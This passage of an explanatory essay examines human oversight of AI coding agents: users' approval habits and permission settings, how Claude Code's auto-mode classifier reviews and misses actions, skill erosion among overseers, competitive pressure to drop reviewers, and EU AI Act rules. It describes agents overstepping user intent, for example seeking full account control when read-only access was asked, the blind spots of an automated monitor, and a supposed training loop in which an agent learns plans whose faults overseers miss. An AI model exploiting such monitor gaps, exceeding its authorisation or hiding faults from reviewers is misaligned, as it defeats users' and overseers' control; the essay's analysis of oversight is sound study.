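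The study doesn't establish which reading is right. It covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people turning off a setting they never wanted. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely. A better test would be to plant errors in unattended runs and count how many users step in.

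Fewer interventions can also be appropriate, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The agent can keep people involved by asking them questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In about 35 percent of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. This lets people make some important decisions even when they aren't watching the agent work. However, the agent chooses what to ask, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask at the wrong moments.

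When agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models took actions, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of those on the simplest tasks, but in 67 percent of those on highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a person where there was none.

Users' settings from mid-2026 fit the view that many people give up the deciding role. Anthropic reports that 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, that 5 percent allowed every shell command, and that another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any program in its language, including one that deletes a folder, so allowing one permits almost everything. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a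 rule let the agent do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

In Yan's experiment, people without a programming background mostly chose "ask" and then approved too much. Many programmers go further and stop the agent from asking. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Some of those users may have been working in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can do little damage, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

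People can stop approving each action and still decide what the work is for. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports early results from a Stanford laboratory that studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. In nearly three quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word. But in over half of the conversations, people delegated a consequential task, meaning one that affects others or is hard to undo. The researchers could not read the conversations and relied on Claude's answers about them.

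### A model in the reviewer's place

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automated review ("auto mode") the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the original version worked.

1. Some actions run without review. The agent can read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project, where version control lets the user restore the old text.
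2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model with instructions on what to block. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first pass flags an action, the model looks again and reasons step by step before it rules.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without trying to get around the block.
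5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The second pass prevents many false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the overeager actions, Claude had tried to help but gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. There were only 52, so the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. After the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, and the share of those attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

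Anthropic justified the new default mainly by comparing it with how people behave in practice. Users approved 97 percent of prompts, and professional testers missed most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. In *Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak similarly justify automated review in Cursor because people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. However, Anthropic concedes that someone who carefully examines every action might lose protection by switching to the new default.

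Anthropic also pointed to its comparison of flagged sessions, in which serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was more common with manual approval (6.3 percent) than in auto mode (2.4 percent). A model graded the sessions, and harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode and because it includes only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of which contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so the comparison can't show how often serious harm occurs in either.

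There was also a commercial reason. Users at business customers that adopted auto mode produced about 25 percent more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for inclusion in a project. These customers weren't a random sample, and more pull requests don't show that the work was better, but they do leave people with more finished work to review. Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has people review their pull requests in the morning. Its staff still decide whether to accept the code, but any emails, deletions or leaks have already happened by then.

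### Whether the user still directs the agent

The classifier is supposed to apply the user's wishes, not its own. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For instance, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't cover deleting the copies on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow an action.

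There is evidence that the user's words affect which actions a classifier blocks. When Anthropic tried a version of its classifier that was given only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. In one case at Anthropic, someone requested read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action, as an attentive user would have.

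In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request) without intending the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier might also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no solution that did more good than harm.

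A classifier also can't act on a wish that the user never expressed. Suppose two mailbox owners both write "clear out old newsletters", but one wants to keep those from a child's school. A permission prompt that lists the messages lets them give different answers. A classifier given the same words and the same action has no basis for treating them differently. It may protect both owners from an obvious disaster, but the one with the unusual preference loses the chance to act on it.

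That loss matters less for owners who would have approved the list without reading it. Owners who used their control well therefore lose the most of it under automated review. They can get some back by writing their own block rules, which auto mode enforces, or by returning to manual approval. For everyone else, the developer's defaults apply, including more than twenty rules on what to block and a definition of which systems count as trusted.

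The user is like a manager whose deputy handles routine requests. The manager still directs the work if they set the limits, learn about doubtful cases and can overrule the deputy. Claude Code's users can set limits and overrule the classifier, but they learn about doubtful cases mainly when it blocks something. Most of the errors that could harm them are actions it wrongly allows.

Returning to manual approval after repeated blocks also has a weakness. The user has to step in when the agent has run into trouble, perhaps after hours of seeing none of its work, and so must make the session's hardest decisions when least prepared for them.

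### How overseeing an agent can erode the skill it needs

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation in 1983. When a machine does most of the work, its operator practises less and knows less about the current state of the system. The operator still has to take over when the machine fails, which tends to be when the task is hardest.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing happens to people who oversee AI agents. They distinguish a slow loss of skill at the task from a quicker loss of situation awareness, the knowledge of what the system is doing and why. A programmer who only approves an agent's changes may lose track of the code within days and become a worse programmer over years. Beginners may never acquire the skills they need to judge the agent.

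This position paper draws on other studies, some of which bear more directly on its argument than others. The evidence on brain activity comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), in which 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no help. Those who used the language model had the weakest connectivity between brain regions while writing. That suggests they put in less mental effort, but weaker connectivity during one task doesn't show that people have lost an ability. The study also didn't test people overseeing an agent.

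Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The drop is consistent with a loss of skill, but the study compared different patients from different months, so something else may have caused it.

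Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed the tests. The Waypoint study showed that both shortcuts are risky. But the research on developers doesn't show that they used fewer shortcuts before they worked with agents. A study that measured the same overseers' catch rates over a year would be much stronger evidence.

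Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could affect an agent's training. Suppose an agent can write its plans in a detailed style or a smooth one, and both kinds contain the same number of faults. Tired users reject 40 percent of the detailed plans, because the faults are visible, and 20 percent of the smooth ones. If the developer trains on approvals, the agent will learn to write smooth plans. Users then catch fewer faults, and the next round of training uses even less reliable approvals. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever training relies on approval instead of careful checking.

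They present this loop as a possibility and don't report observing all of it in a deployed agent, but parts of it do occur. Cursor trains its coding agent on users' sessions, and Wen and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF made wrong answers more convincing.

### Ways to keep overseers able

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the agents' interfaces and to the workplaces that use the agents. An interface could have people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement. It could also group related actions into one review and leave simple checks to a program, so that people save their attention for decisions that need it.

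Employers could plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. They could also rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and avoid appointing reviewers who benefit when the output passes. Planted errors and compulsory breaks don't rely on tired people noticing that they are tired.

These measures have drawbacks. Tracking how long people take over each decision is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge their performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed may just wait before clicking. Early evidence suggests that users dislike interfaces that make them rely less on AI, so a company that adopts such interfaces may lose customers. Mitchell and colleagues take most of the measures from research on other kinds of automation and call for studies of how well these measures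 work with agents.

They also answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The evidence on adaptation is mixed. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues improved quickly once they saw their results, but users of real agents often don't find out what they missed. Programming skill also helped the programmers more than experience with agents did, which suggests that practice with agents won't make up for lost expertise.

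Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but they don't accept another objection, that these tools will solve the problem. They point out that explanations can be wrong, and that people need the skills they are at risk of losing to judge those explanations. Better tools also can't help a person who has been approving actions for too many hours.

The last objection is that well-aligned agents won't need oversight. Supporters of oversight reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on people's preferences can't produce them if the people are poor judges. The second point doesn't apply to training on other kinds of feedback. Such training might produce a more reliable agent, but it wouldn't keep people in the deciding role, which is the promised benefit of choice-level feedback.

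### The competitive case for removing people

Even a skilled overseer takes time, and a competitor might do without one. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that AI systems that only advise people will lose out to agents that act by themselves. The economic part of the argument uses Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the time needed for each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of the whole process.

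The incentive to remove the person grows as the agent gets faster, for example in a job where a person spends 10 minutes on review.

| Agent's working time | Total with review | Gain in speed from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 times |
| 30 seconds | 10.5 minutes | 21 times |

Gwern's main historical example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the program did most of the analysis and players chose among its suggestions. From around 2007, human errors, even slips of the mouse, decided more and more games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

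Chess has a fixed goal, so a person whose choices win fewer games adds nothing. But an owner's choices about a mailbox partly determine what counts as success, so an agent being faster is not evidence that those choices are unnecessary. Gwern's argument is stronger when a reviewer only checks for mistakes, though its strength then depends on how good they are at it.

Suppose 5 percent of the jobs in the table contain an error that takes eight hours to repair if missed. A reviewer who catches half of these errors saves an average of 12 minutes per job, which is more than the 10 minutes the review takes. A reviewer who catches only 14 percent, about the rate among Anthropic's testers, saves a little over 3 minutes, so a company would do better without that review. Habit and loss of skill therefore add to the competitive pressure to remove reviewers, because they lead reviewers to catch fewer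 errors.

Developers also face this pressure when they choose a training method. Those who use MONA, for example, give up strategies that an overseer can't foresee, so their agents may perform worse than agents trained on results alone.

Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, whatever its capability. The two positions are compatible, because a developer can make a capable agent wait for approval but may lose customers to a rival whose agent doesn't wait.

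AI development is a useful test because the companies involved compete hard and have the best agents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, and that people remained involved even where agents had automated parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code.

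This is good evidence that people were still needed there in October 2026. However, a change counts towards the 88 percent whether a person designed it or only nudged the agent, so the figure doesn't show who made the important decisions. It also describes a single moment, so it can't settle Gwern's argument, which is about a trend.

METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic suggests larger gains from AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.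 The result concerns help from AI and doesn't show that Anthropic gained speed by taking people out of decisions. But if the gains are real, they give rivals a reason to delegate more.

### What the law requires

A company that weighs the cost of review against the cost of repairs may leave out harm to other people. The law can correct for this. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong.

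The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Its strictest rule covers systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, automated review might be enough if a competent person can follow the work and step in. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the article would normally cover an agent that sorts job applications but would not cover one that organizes its owner's email.

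The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most of these uses from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, partly because the technical standards for companies were not ready. Mitchell and colleagues add that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision. An employer could appoint an overseer, provide a stop button and train the person once, and a year later the overseer could still be missing most of the system's mistakes.
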